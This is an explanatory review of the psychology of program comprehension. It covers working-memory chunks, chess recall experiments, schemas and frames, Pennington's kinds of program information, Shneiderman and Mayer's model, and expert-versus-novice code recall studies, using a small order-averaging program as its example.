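# Chunking, programming plans and expert schemas in code understanding

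## Chunks, schemas and the kinds of information in a program

Program comprehension is working out what source code does and how it does it. Programmers spend a lot of time on it. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) cites an estimate that more than half of professional programming time went into maintaining existing programs, most of which somebody else had written. Psychologists took up the subject in the 1970s and borrowed most of their ideas from research on memory, chess and the reading of stories. They broadly agree that experienced programmers read code in meaningful groups of lines, but disagree about what the groups are. On one account, they are the loops, conditionals and sequences of the program text. On another, they are standard solutions to standard problems, such as counting or searching, whose lines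 may lie far apart. A more recent question is whether the patterns in a programmer's memory have counterparts in the patterns that recur inside trained neural networks.

### Memory and the chunk

Psychologists distinguish short-term memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at the moment, from long-term memory, which holds what they have learned. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) gives the usual estimates that short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, and that long-term memory can last a lifetime and has no known size limit. Many psychologists now call short-term memory working memory, because people manipulate what they hold there, and some regard it as the currently active part of long-term memory rather than a separate store. On either view, someone reading code cannot hold all of a program of any substantial length in working memory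 at once.

In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the American psychologist George Miller concluded that short-term memory is limited by the number of items it holds rather than by the amount of information in them. He called these items chunks. A chunk is a group that memory holds and retrieves as one unit, whatever its size. Miller measured information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people would manage long lists of items that carry little information but only very short lists of items that carry a lot. In an experiment by a researcher named Hayes, however, people could repeat about nine binary digits, worth one bit each, and about five words drawn from a set of a thousand, worth about ten bits each. The information they held rose from roughly 9 bits to 50, while the number of items fell only from nine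 to five.

A person can therefore hold more by making the chunks bigger. The 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are too many to repeat after one hearing. Split into threes, with each three replaced by its value as a number from 0 to 7, they become 5 0 4 7 1 6, which most people can manage. Sidney Smith, who ran the experiment that Miller describes, practised recodings of this kind until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. He also taught them to 20 other people, who improved after five or ten minutes of study, but by less than the arithmetic predicted. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or a person loses the next group while still working on the last one. A recoding therefore helps much less when a person understands it but hasn't practised it.

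Researchers are still discussing the size of the limit. Miller estimated seven chunks, give or take two, and Finley reports that this was later revised to four, give or take one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes experiments in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), researchers still debate how to define and measure the resource that runs out.

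The vague definition of a chunk is a bigger problem than the uncertainty about how many chunks memory can hold. Five short words could be counted as five chunks or, by speech sounds, as about 15, and Miller admitted that psychologists were "not very definite about what constitutes a chunk". Without an independent way to find where one chunk ends and the next begins, anyone can explain any recall score afterwards by choosing chunks of the right size.

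### The chess experiment

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players, but can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated his test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On nine other positions, from a book of chess puzzles, they scored 81, 49 and 33 per cent respectively.

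The experimenters then put the same pieces on random squares. Skill now made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions (later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards). The master's advantage therefore comes from long-term memory rather than a larger short-term memory. He remembers many arrangements that turn up in real games, so he can take in several pieces at once as one familiar arrangement. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each arrangement, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory.

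Chase and Simon found the boundaries between chunks by timing the gaps between one piece and the next. In a second task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and the pieces they placed after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of over two seconds in the memory task as a boundary. To check this, they examined how successive pieces were related on the board. Pieces placed in quick succession defended one another, stood on adjacent squares, or were of the same colour and type far more often than chance would produce. Across the long pauses, most of these relations occurred at about their chance frequency. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or the pieces around a castled king.

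If short-term memory has the same number of places for everybody, the master should have recalled larger chunks than the other players, but no more of them. His early chunks, at least, were larger, with the first averaging 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. But he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.7 and 5.3. There was only one player at each level, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Chase and Simon suggested that the master may have organised his chunks into some larger structure, or may have worked out from general knowledge where some of the pieces ought to be. The second explanation goes beyond the idea of a chunk, because it has the player supplying pieces he does not remember seeing.

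### Schemas and slots

Psychologists call general knowledge of that sort a schema, meaning a stored general pattern with slots that a particular case fills. The idea goes back to Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) uses the word "script" for a schema of a routine activity, and gives an everyday example. In its three-sentence story, John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers can tell that John ate the lasagna and that somebody brought him a bill, although the story mentions neither. Their restaurant schema has a slot for the customer, which John fills, and a slot for the food, which the lasagna fills. It also has a slot for a waiter, and readers assume there was one even though the story doesn't name one.

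People share such knowledge to a surprising degree. When 33 students each listed the usual actions of a restaurant visit, only four of their 730 entries came from a single student. This knowledge also affects how people remember particular texts. After reading stories about routine activities, people tended to confuse actions stated in the story with actions implied only by the script.

*A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) gave the idea of a schema a more exact form, called a frame, for use in both psychology and artificial intelligence. A frame has slots, with conditions on what may fill them. The waiter slot, for example, must be filled by a person. Slots also have default values, which hold until better information replaces them. These defaults explain a typical kind of error. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) mentions an experiment in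 which people who had been in an office later recalled books or filing cabinets that were not there. A false memory that matches a schema's default is rather good evidence that the person has that schema, and the same reasoning applies to a programmer who "remembers" a line that the program did not contain. Schemas can also contain other schemas, as the schema of an office building contains that of an office.

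Brewer and Nakamura acknowledge that schema theory has limits. People can recall that the typewriter in the office was an Underwood, which they couldn't do if memory kept only general patterns, so memory must also keep some particulars. They also report that colleagues from other traditions find schema theory vague, which is a fair complaint when a theorist doesn't say which schemas people have and what slots those schemas contain.

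Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, applied Miller's idea of chunks to groups of program statements whose combined function a reader recognises. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes schemas for code as Minsky does, with slots. A counting schema, for example, has slots for the counter's starting value and for the step that increases it.

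### A small program

The following program reads one month's orders, one number for each client, and calculates the average order over all clients and the average over only the clients who ordered something. It is adapted from a COBOL fragment that Pennington analysed. COBOL is a business language whose statements resemble English.

```
 1   count = 0
 2   total = 0
 3   inactive = 0
 4   order = read()
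 5   while order is not END:
 6       count = count + 1
 7       total = total + order
 8       if order is 0: inactive = inactive + 1
 9       order = read()
10   active = count - inactive
11   average_all = total / count
12   average_active = total / active
13   print average_active
```

An equals sign stores the value on its right under the name on its left. `read()` fetches the next order, or the marker END when the list has run out, and the computer repeats the indented lines until `read()` fetches END. Suppose there are three clients, with orders of 10, 0 and 20.

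| Moment | order | count | total | inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pass | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| After the second pass | 20 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| After the third pass | END | 3 | 30 | 1 |

Line 10 then calculates the number of active clients, 3 − 1 = 2. Line 11 calculates the average over all clients, 30 / 3 = 10, and line 12 calculates the average over active clients, 30 / 2 = 15. Line 13 prints 15. Like the COBOL original, the program computes the average over all clients but never uses it.

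### Four kinds of information in one text

Pennington drew four diagrams of this program, each highlighting one set of relations between its parts and obscuring others. She took them from computer scientists' formal analyses and meant them to describe the program's text. They may or may not also describe how a programmer mentally represents the program.

A diagram of function shows what the program is for. The whole task is at the top, and below it are the goals of computing the two averages and printing one of them. The average over active clients breaks down into counting those clients, summing the orders and dividing. The diagram shows little about how the program does this. The hierarchy of goals would be the same even if the program went through the list once to count clients and again to add up orders. A reader can infer that the summing comes before the dividing, but only from knowing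 what an average is.

Data flow is the path of values from one statement to the statements that use them. `total` starts at line 2, grows at line 7 and is used in the divisions at lines 11 and 12. `inactive` goes from lines 3 and 8 into line 10, whose result goes into line 12. Data flow makes it easy to find everything that happens to a value. It also shows part of the order of events, since line 12 cannot run until `total` and `active` both exist. But it does not put line 6 before line 7, and swapping them would not change the program's answers.

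Control flow is the order in which the computer executes the statements. Lines 1 to 4 run once, lines 5 to 9 form a loop with a conditional at line 8, and lines 10 to 13 run once at the end. The layout of the text shows most of this, though not in every language. In the COBOL version, the loop body is at the bottom, below the averages. A reader who wants to know what `count` is for has to search for the name through lines 1, 6, 10 and 11. It is also hard to see from the sequence alone that lines 6, 7 and 8 all serve the division at line 12.

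The last diagram pairs states with the actions they trigger, a form that psychologists also use to model human skills. If `order` is above 0, lines 6, 7 and 9 act on it. If it is 0, line 8 adds one to `inactive` as well. If it is END, the program goes on to the averages. "What happens if?" questions are easiest to answer from this diagram. For example, if every client ordered nothing, `active` is 0 and line 12 tries to divide by zero. A reader who follows the program's purpose, or traces it on ordinary orders, can easily miss that case. The diagram hides the overall sequence and the higher goals.

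Other kinds of instructions also contain these four kinds of information. Pennington compares a program to a recipe for spaghetti carbonara, where a cook who follows the steps in order may not notice until late that half the cheese was meant for the table. No single layout makes all four kinds easy to see, and a reader who has to remember a program within the memory limits Miller described will presumably favour some over others.

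Most of the argument has been about two of the candidates, control units and programming plans. Control units are sequences, loops and conditionals, and they follow the control flow. If experts organise memory by control units, they store the example as a setup block (lines 1 to 4), a loop (5 to 9) and a block of calculations (10 to 13). Programming plans are schemas for standard ways of reaching a programming goal, and they follow function and data flow. If experts organise memory by plans, they group line 1 with line 6, which together count the clients, and line 2 with line 7, which together sum the orders. Lines 1 and 2 would then be in different groups even though they are adjacent.

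The chess results don't show which of these two proposals better describes how experts organise code in memory. Pennington observes that such experiments show that experts see meaningful patterns quickly, but reveal much less about the principles behind those patterns. The proposals make different predictions, which she went on to test with professional programmers. A reader who stores control units should find it easier to say the order in which things happen than what a line is for, and the reverse should be true of a reader who stores plans.

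## How readers build meaning by grouping lines of code

Shneiderman and Mayer's 1979 model addresses how a reader gets from separate statements to chunks of any kind. It does not settle whether those chunks follow control units or programming plans. At the time, research on programmers consisted of unconnected experiments on topics such as comments and flowcharts. Shneiderman and Mayer wanted one model to cover writing, understanding, debugging and modifying programs, as well as learning to program. They regarded understanding as part of debugging, modifying and learning.

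### Syntactic and semantic knowledge

In the model, code enters short-term memory, which holds about seven chunks and does little analysis. It then passes to working memory, which in this model is a separate store that lasts longer but is not permanent. There, the reader combines the code with two kinds of knowledge from long-term memory.

Syntactic knowledge is knowledge of a particular language's notation. To read the order-averaging program, a reader must know that an equals sign stores a value and that the computer repeats the indented lines. In Pascal, a colon followed by an equals sign stores a value, and a semicolon separates statements. People learn such details by rote and forget them easily because they are arbitrary. One language's details can also interfere with another's. Students who came to Pascal from FORTRAN, an early language for scientific calculation, found storing values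 simple but often left out the colon and the semicolon.

Semantic knowledge consists of layers of programming concepts that don't depend on the language. Near the bottom is the idea of storing a value under a name. Above it are small procedures, such as adding up a list or finding the larger of two values, and then general strategies, such as sorting. Higher still is knowledge of a field in which people use programs, such as airline reservations. People acquire semantic knowledge by solving problems and relating new concepts to old ones. A second language is usually easier to learn than the first because the learner needs only new syntax for familiar concepts. But Shneiderman and Mayer expected that a language built on very different concepts, such as LISP, could be at least as hard to learn as the first.

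In *On the Nature of Programmer Expertise*, Parnin, Siegmund and Peitek (2017) argue, by contrast, that the elements of programming expertise are unstable, short-lived and often impossible to transfer. This may still be compatible with the 1979 model, which counts the names of library functions as syntactic knowledge. A professional may have a great deal of such knowledge that becomes useless when the tools change.

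### From thirteen statements to one description

The reader uses both kinds of knowledge to build what Shneiderman and Mayer call an internal semantics, a layered mental representation of what the program does. The reader works out what a small group of statements does, then combines several such groups into a larger one, and continues until the whole program makes sense. The table shows this process for the order-averaging program.

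| Level | What the reader has in mind | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | "Add one to `count`", and twelve others | Each line separately |
| Small groups | Start three running figures at zero | 1–3 |
| | Fetch the orders one by one until they run out | 4, 5, 9 |
| | Update the running figures for one client | 6–8 |
| | Calculate the averages | 10–12 |
| | Print one of them | 13 |
| Larger groups | Collect the month's figures | 1–9 |
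| | Report an average based on them | 10–13 |
| Whole program | Report the average order among clients who ordered something | 1–13 |

Readers use syntactic knowledge mostly at the first level, where they establish that line 6 adds one to the number stored in `count`. Short-term memory cannot hold thirteen facts of this kind, but it can hold five groups. A reader need not complete every level. Someone might gather from the variable names that the program reports an average without working out what line 8 is for, and a beginner might follow every line without noticing that together they produce an average.

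Shneiderman and Mayer's comparison with Miller's binary digits is inexact, because a person who remembers 5 can always recover 101, while a person who remembers "count the clients" can write lines that do so but may not match the original. The model therefore predicts that experienced readers will remember a program's meaning better than its wording, and that a reader who has understood a program can rewrite it in another language fairly easily. When Shneiderman asked people to memorise programs, the advanced programmers made errors that fit the first prediction, changing the wording but keeping the meaning.

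The model also separates two sources of error in a working program. A programmer may have the right internal semantics but write statements that don't express them, for instance by typing `total` for `count` in line 6. Or the internal semantics may not fit the problem. The division by zero at line 12 is an error of the second kind. Each statement does what the programmer intended, but the programmer did not think of a month without orders. Shneiderman and Mayer point out that such errors may force a programmer to reconsider the whole strategy.

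### Jumps and the IF experiment

Many early languages had a GOTO statement, which sends the computer to a labelled line elsewhere in the program. Shneiderman and Mayer claim that arbitrary jumps hinder chunking, because the reader can no longer tell what a group of statements does by looking only at those statements. Suppose a GOTO elsewhere in the order-averaging program could send the computer to line 7. The computer might then add an order to `total` without running line 6, and `count` would no longer match the number of orders in the total. The reader could not see this from the loop alone. To be sure of what lines 5 to 9 do, the reader would have to search the program for jumps into them while trying to remember a group that is still incomplete.

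Computer scientists were already arguing against GOTO on other grounds. B. A. Sheil observed in 1981 that when people recommend a programming method as easier or less prone to error, "the claims that are made are all basically psychological" (quoted in *The psychology of the user*). Such claims need evidence about readers, but Shneiderman and Mayer offer no experiment comparing programs with and without arbitrary jumps.

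The closest they come is a comparison of two FORTRAN statements. An arithmetic IF sends the computer to one of three numbered lines, depending on whether a value is negative, zero or positive. A logical IF tests whether a condition is true, as line 8 does. Twenty-four first-term students and 24 advanced programmers answered questions about short programs that used one form or the other. The novices did better with the logical IF, while the advanced programmers did equally well with both. Shneiderman and Mayer concluded that the novices struggled with the arithmetic IF's more complex syntax, while the advanced programmers easily converted either form into the same internal semantics.

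That is a reasonable interpretation, but the programs may have been too easy for the advanced group to show a difference. The researchers wanted the experiment repeated with longer and more complex programs. If anything, the result counts slightly against them as evidence about jumps, since the arithmetic IF is a three-way jump and the advanced programmers coped well with it. It isn't a clean test, though, because a FORTRAN programmer could also put a GOTO after a logical IF.

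### Comments as ready-made chunks

If readers understand a program by working out what each group of lines does, a comment that states a group's function should help more than one that restates a single line. Shneiderman and Mayer tested this by giving the same 26-line FORTRAN program to 60 students finishing their first programming course. For 30 students, the program began with a five-line comment describing it at a high level. For the other 30, it had many short comments, each describing the next line or two. The students made three changes to the program, studied it for another five minutes and then wrote down as much of it as they could remember.

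The group with the high-level comment did better at both tasks, though the groups differed reliably only on the two harder changes, not on the first and easiest. There was no third group without comments, so the high-level comment may have helped, the line-by-line comments may have got in the way, or both. In an earlier experiment with 59 students, those who had a commented program understood it better than those who had an uncommented one, but that experiment did not distinguish between kinds of comment. In a debugging task that followed, 12 of 28 students found an error in the commented version and 10 of 30 in the uncommented version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

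*Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. Students and people from industry did four exercises in understanding and maintaining programs. Some had code with labels that named the algorithms, and the others had code without labels. The labels improved comprehension. This fits the model well, because a reader with a label can know what a group of lines does without having to recognise it. The result doesn't show that readers without labels would have grouped the lines in the same way.

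Shneiderman (1982) reported a result that fits this account less well in *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*. He gave 57 students a 223-line Pascal program that maintained lists of items, along with a summary of its commands. One group also had a page and a half of pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English, and another had a diagram of the four tables that stored its data. The group with the diagram had the highest average score on each of the 15 questions, including those about the steps of a procedure. The pseudocode group did not differ reliably from the group with only the summary.

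This is odd if readers need to be told what each group of lines does. The pseudocode had lines such as "Search for given list name in Title array", which describes the purpose of several statements. Shneiderman suggests that a good aid provides information that is hard to get from the code itself, and the students could perhaps work out the steps from the code more easily than the layout of the data. That is plausible, but it is a separate principle that is not part of the 1979 model.

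### The modularity experiments

A modular program is divided into subroutines, separate pieces of code that other parts of the program can call. A subroutine with a clear function should make a natural chunk. Shneiderman and Mayer tested this with students of two assembly languages, which are close to the machine's own instructions. In each class, students received one of three versions of a program and took a comprehension test.

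| Version of the program | First class: 30 students | Second class: 39 students |
|---|---|---|
| Modules with clear functions | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| One continuous sequence | 77.3 | 60.8 |
| Modules without clear functions | 67.9 | 57.8 |

The averages in the first class are in the order the model predicts. Dividing a program into arbitrary pieces appears to be worse than not dividing it at all, which makes sense if readers can't find a function for the pieces. But each version had only ten students, and the differences were significant only at the .08 level, meaning that differences this large would turn up about eight times in a hundred if the versions were equally easy. Psychologists usually require fewer than five. Some of the best students in the class happened to get the arbitrary modules and scored well anyway, so the true difference may be larger.

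In the second class, the well-designed modules had the lowest average score, although the differences were not significant. Shneiderman and Mayer attribute this to the instructor not emphasising subroutines or requiring them in homework, and to subroutines being more complicated in the second language. This explanation agrees with the model, since readers cannot form chunks using knowledge they lack, but Shneiderman and Mayer proposed it after seeing the scores. They also conclude that modules help experienced programmers, although everyone in both classes was still learning the language.

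They explain their flowchart experiments in much the same way. Flowcharts made no overall difference to comprehension or debugging, but students at Purdue, who had been trained to use them, did somewhat better with them, while students at Indiana, who had not, did worse. They suggest that a flowchart may help a reader translate syntax into meaning, or may just be more syntax. Since the model fits both outcomes, flowchart experiments can test it only if someone predicts in advance which readers will benefit.

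### Where a chunk begins and ends

Shneiderman and Mayer acknowledge that they developed the model after examining the results of these experiments, so the experiments can't count as tests of it. A more serious problem, which Miller left open, is that no rule determines where one chunk ends and the next begins. Many overlapping groups of statements have a recognisable function. In the table above, lines 1, 2 and 3 are grouped because they all set a figure to zero, but line 1 could just as well be grouped with line 6, as a reader who stores plans would do. Shneiderman and Mayer's argument about jumps emphasises local information, which seems to favour grouping neighbouring lines, but they don't say that chunks must be formed this way.

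Later theorists had to specify what programmers group into chunks. Siegmund's review *Program Comprehension* notes that chunking starts from individual statements in Shneiderman and Mayer's account and from control constructs such as loops in Pennington's. Chunks might also consist of programming plans. According to Siegmund, chunking explains only part of comprehension, because programmers who know a program's subject tend to start with a guess about its purpose and look for confirmation in the code. They build up from the statements mainly when they have no such guess or when some part of the code doesn't fit it.

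Shneiderman and Mayer proposed a way to observe chunks directly. Programmers would mark the segments of a program with nested brackets in the left margin, and Shneiderman and Mayer predicted that more experienced programmers would nest them more deeply. The brackets would also let a researcher compare one reader's groups with another's. But a bracket can only enclose neighbouring lines. A programmer who thinks of lines 1 and 6 as a unit could not mark them without including the lines between, so the method would favour control units over plans.

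*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) calls chunking a critical process in program comprehension, but says it is difficult to use theories of comprehension to predict how developers will behave across a wide range of tasks.

### Working memory while tracing a program

Researchers can test the model's memory limit without knowing what the chunks are. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) studied people working out by hand what a program would print. In their first experiment, 15 people saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each. They later recalled an average of 6.5 values when the names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were common nouns, but the difference was not reliable.

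In the second experiment, people calculated a new variable from earlier ones on each line and could not look back. Of their 101 errors, 53 were consistent with using the value of the wrong variable, and the rest were probably slips in arithmetic. The typical arithmetic slip came around the third or fourth line, while the typical mix-up came at the seventh, when there were six earlier values to confuse. People overloaded in this way seem to remember the values but lose track of which variable each belongs to.

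In the third experiment, people could see the whole program, but each expression was blurred unless the mouse pointer was over it. In just under half of the trials they worked down from the top, and in the others they started from the last line and looked up values as they needed them. Those who started from the end went back to each line 1.37 more times on average, which Crichton and colleagues interpret as a sign of forgetting. Moving around a program with an earlier step unfinished seems to burden memory, as the argument against GOTO assumes. When the experimenters split the program into functions and showed one function at a time, the two strategies no longer differed reliably.

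These experiments establish that there is a limit for chunking to overcome, but they don't test chunking itself. The programs were random arithmetic with no purpose to recognise, much like chess pieces placed on random squares, and Crichton and colleagues expect people to trace a program with a familiar structure differently. The variables in these programs also never changed once set, whereas `count` and `total` change on every pass through the loop.

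### Brain imaging

Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, looked for chunking with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen where the brain is active. Eleven people took part, three of them professional programmers. In one condition, they worked out the output of short unfamiliar programs whose variable names didn't hint at what the code did, such as `result` instead of `reversedWord`. In the other, they decided whether a program did the same thing as one they had studied shortly before. The first condition was meant to force readers to build up meaning statement by statement, and the second to let them rely on what they already knew.

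Brodmann area 39, a region towards the back of the brain, was active when people read the unfamiliar programs and less active than at rest when they read the familiar ones. Because this region helps to combine information from different sources, Siegmund and colleagues take its activity as evidence that readers were combining statements into chunks.

Inferring chunking from activity in area 39 is weak, mostly for reasons given in the paper's own discussion. Area 39 is also involved in reading words, processing numbers, retrieving memories, attention and reasoning, so its activity could reflect any of these. It was about as active when people searched for missing semicolons and brackets, which requires no chunking, although participants said they couldn't help reading for meaning as they searched. The two main conditions also involved different tasks, with people calculating a program's output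 in one and recognising a program from about an hour earlier in the other. The safer conclusion is that familiar code takes less effort. Several regions, including some involved in language, were less active when people read the familiar programs, even though the experimenters had chosen programs that took about equally long in both conditions.

The distinction between syntactic and semantic knowledge has better evidence. Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations in form*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 45 Python programmers as they read 160 lines of code, one item at a time. Some lines broke Python's rules, and others followed the rules but had an implausible meaning. Implausible meanings caused a negative shift in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after the item appeared, and broken rules caused a positive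 shift at 500 to 800 milliseconds. Experiments on reading sentences have found both responses too.

The more skilled programmers responded more strongly to broken syntax rules, but no more strongly to implausible meanings. The first result seems to conflict with the idea that syntactic knowledge stays arbitrary and poorly integrated. With practice, the rules of a language seem to become part of how a person reads it. The result for meaning is weaker evidence about the model, because Kuo and Prat varied everyday associations between names rather than programming concepts such as summing or sorting. Each trial also showed only one line of code, so the study could not test how readers group lines.

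*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* bears more directly on what the groups are. In 15 programmers with at least five years' experience, patterns of activity in frontal and parietal regions distinguished programs built around a loop from programs built around a conditional. Experts' brains evidently register this difference, but they may register others too, and the finding doesn't show that experts store programs as loops and conditionals.

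### Eye movements and code shown in pieces

*GazePrinter* (2026) describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which 20 programmers read C programs containing repetitive constructs. They tended to skim the code that followed a recurring pattern. This fits the idea that they had grouped the pattern into a chunk and needed only to recognise it again, but people may also skim repetition because they don't expect to learn anything from it.

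Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, tested showing code to readers in ready-made chunks. Fifty-three people with beginner or intermediate experience each read three short Java programs. One program appeared all at once, one character by character, as in many AI chat tools, and one in syntactic units. For instance, the empty frame of a loop appeared first, then its conditions, then its contents. Compared with the character-by-character display, the syntactic units led people to look at fewer places for longer, and several participants said the overall structure was easier to see.

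They did not understand or remember the programs any better. On seven-question quizzes, the average memory scores were 4.36 with syntactic units and 4.43 with single characters, and the average comprehension scores were 5.00 and 4.93. The programs were short enough to fit on one screen, so the readers may not have needed much help. The display also followed Java's grammar, and readers cannot recognise the function of a piece such as an empty loop frame until its contents appear. Revealing code in groups with a recognisable function would test the 1979 model more closely.

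## What experts and novices remember of a program

Experimenters can show readers code in ready-made groups to test whether those groups help, but this doesn't reveal which groups the readers would have formed on their own. To find out, psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s often adapted the memory test from the chess experiments. People studied a program for a few minutes, then wrote down as much of it as they could from memory.

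Someone who knows nothing about programming has to memorise each line, or even each symbol, as a separate item, and soon reaches the limit that Miller described. A reader who recognises groups of lines, or chunks, can hold a similar number of chunks and then write out the lines in each. Experts should therefore recall more of a working program than novices do, but lose much of that lead when the experimenter shuffles the lines, because most of the familiar chunks are gone. Lines that a person writes in one burst, or always recalls together, probably belong to the same chunk, and the person's mistakes give some idea of what they stored.

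Shneiderman (1976), in *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior*, argued that recall also measures comprehension, because people absorb complex material in meaningful chunks and so have to understand it before they can memorise it.

### Working programs and shuffled programs

Shneiderman gave 79 people two FORTRAN listings. One was a working 20-line program that reads 40 numbers and keeps separate counts and totals for those above a test value and for the rest. The other was 17 lines from a payroll program, in random order. People had three minutes to memorise each listing and four minutes to write it down, and half of them saw the working program first. A line counted as correct only if it was identical to the original and in roughly the right place.

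| Experience | People | Lines recalled, working program (of 20) | Lines recalled, shuffled program (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of a first FORTRAN course | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| End of the first course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking more advanced courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and teaching staff | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

In Shneiderman's experiment, the most experienced group recalled 2.4 times as much of the working program as the beginners, but only 1.6 times as much of the shuffled one. Shneiderman concluded that experienced programmers hold chunks larger than a single statement, and can treat a whole loop or conditional as one unit.

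Shneiderman also pointed out that five or six shuffled lines is within Miller's limit, if one line counts as one chunk. That comparison is loose, because three minutes is long enough to put a good deal into long-term memory. He also thought that nonprogrammers memorise the separate symbols in a line, which would mean their four lines contained far more than seven chunks.

The two listings came from different programs, so they differed in more than their order. The working one opened with four similar lines that set variables to zero, and even the nonprogrammers seemed to remember these as a group. After critics objected, Shneiderman's group ran a second experiment with a single 74-line program, intact for half of the people and shuffled for the other half. Sixteen nonprogrammers and 16 experienced graduate students had 15 minutes to study it and five minutes to write down what they remembered.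 The experienced students recalled 24.8 lines of the intact version and 18.9 of the shuffled version, a reliable difference. The nonprogrammers recalled 13.1 and 10.1 lines. That difference was not reliable, but with only eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Shneiderman had hoped for stronger results. The experienced students led by 11.7 lines on the intact program and 8.8 on the shuffled one, so they kept three quarters of their advantage. He thought people had raised their scores on the shuffled version by writing down the many CONTINUE statements and other repetitive lines, without trying to follow the program in order.

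In Shneiderman's first experiment, the experienced programmers sometimes changed the numbers that label statements, or moved lines in ways that did not affect the output. Writing line 7 of the order-averaging program before line 6 would be one such mistake. Shneiderman took these errors as a sign that experts store a program's meaning and reconstruct the wording when they write. But he mentions the errors only informally and gives no count of them for any group. People who could reproduce only a third of the program also had much less opportunity to make them.

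In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) tested recall of a single 31-line program in ALGOL W, a teaching language. The 53 participants were 24 students beginning their first course in the language, 23 who had just finished it, and six experts who taught it. Half of each group saw the program intact and half saw it shuffled. In each of five rounds, participants studied the program for two minutes and then had three minutes to recall it.

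Recall of the intact program rose with skill, but experts did not reliably outperform beginners on the shuffled one. The experts' lead on the intact program grew from round to round, whereas in chess most of the difference between strong and weak players appears after the first glance. McKeithen and colleagues suggest that a chess player recognises an arrangement of pieces at once, while a programmer needs several readings to work out what the parts of a program do.

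In the final round, all three experts who saw the intact program and ten of the 12 intermediate students recalled the line that opens the loop for reading in the data. None of the 12 beginners did, although most of them remembered the BEGIN on the first line. Three later lines swap two stored values by keeping one of them in a temporary place. Two of the experts recalled the middle step of the swap, compared with one intermediate student and no beginners. McKeithen and colleagues explain that experts have used such devices many times and recognise them as chunks. This is plausible, but a difference between two experts and one student is weak evidence.

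*Memory for the Random* (Gobet and Oliver, 2016) describes an experiment in which Barfield (1986) gave 221 people three minutes to study a 25-line BASIC program. Some saw it in working order, some saw its lines shuffled, and some saw whole modules shuffled with the lines within each kept in order. Experts remembered less when the lines were shuffled, but not when the modules were. People who had taken at most one programming course did about equally well on all three versions. Barfield took the experts' result as support for chunking, since experts should still recognize a chunk when it moves to another part of the program.

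Guerin and Matthews (1990) got a different result with a 116-line COBOL program, which 104 people had ten minutes to study. Recall fell when they shuffled the modules, fell further when they shuffled the lines within modules, and was lowest when they did both. To explain the difference, they suggested that BASIC programmers are less sensitive to a program's meaning than users of other languages. Program length may be a simpler explanation, since 25 lines contain few modules for a reader to relate to one another. In either case, the researchers chose the module boundaries, so the results show that seeing related lines together helps experts, but not that experts' own chunks have the same boundaries.

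### Which lines people recall together

Beth Adelson (1981) studied how people organise code when its order doesn't help them. In her experiment, as Gobet and Oliver describe it, five undergraduates who had completed a course in the programming language PPL and five lecturers in PPL saw 16 lines of code, one at a time and in random order, for 20 seconds each. They then had eight minutes to recall the lines, and repeated the procedure nine times. The lines came from three complete routines, so people could group them by routine, with about five lines in each group, or by type of statement, with about three.

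The novices grouped the lines mainly by syntax, and the experts mainly by routine. Adelson counted lines as one chunk if a person recalled them with pauses of less than ten seconds. By this measure, the experts' chunks averaged 3.5 lines and the novices' 2.4.

Later writers disagree about what the experts' grouping was based on. Adelson concluded that experts organise code by function, and Détienne and the *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of research on programmers' mental representations give the same interpretation. Pennington points out that the experts also grouped the routines themselves, by the similarity of their procedures rather than by their purpose.

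The two readings concern different levels of the experts' organisation. At the lower level, the experts put the lines of each routine back together, which fits either reading because those lines share a purpose and also run as one procedure. Pennington's point is about the higher level, where the evidence is slight. With only three routines, a higher level can only mean that two were closer to each other than to the third. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts organise code by something deeper than syntax, but very little evidence about whether they organise it by function or by procedure.

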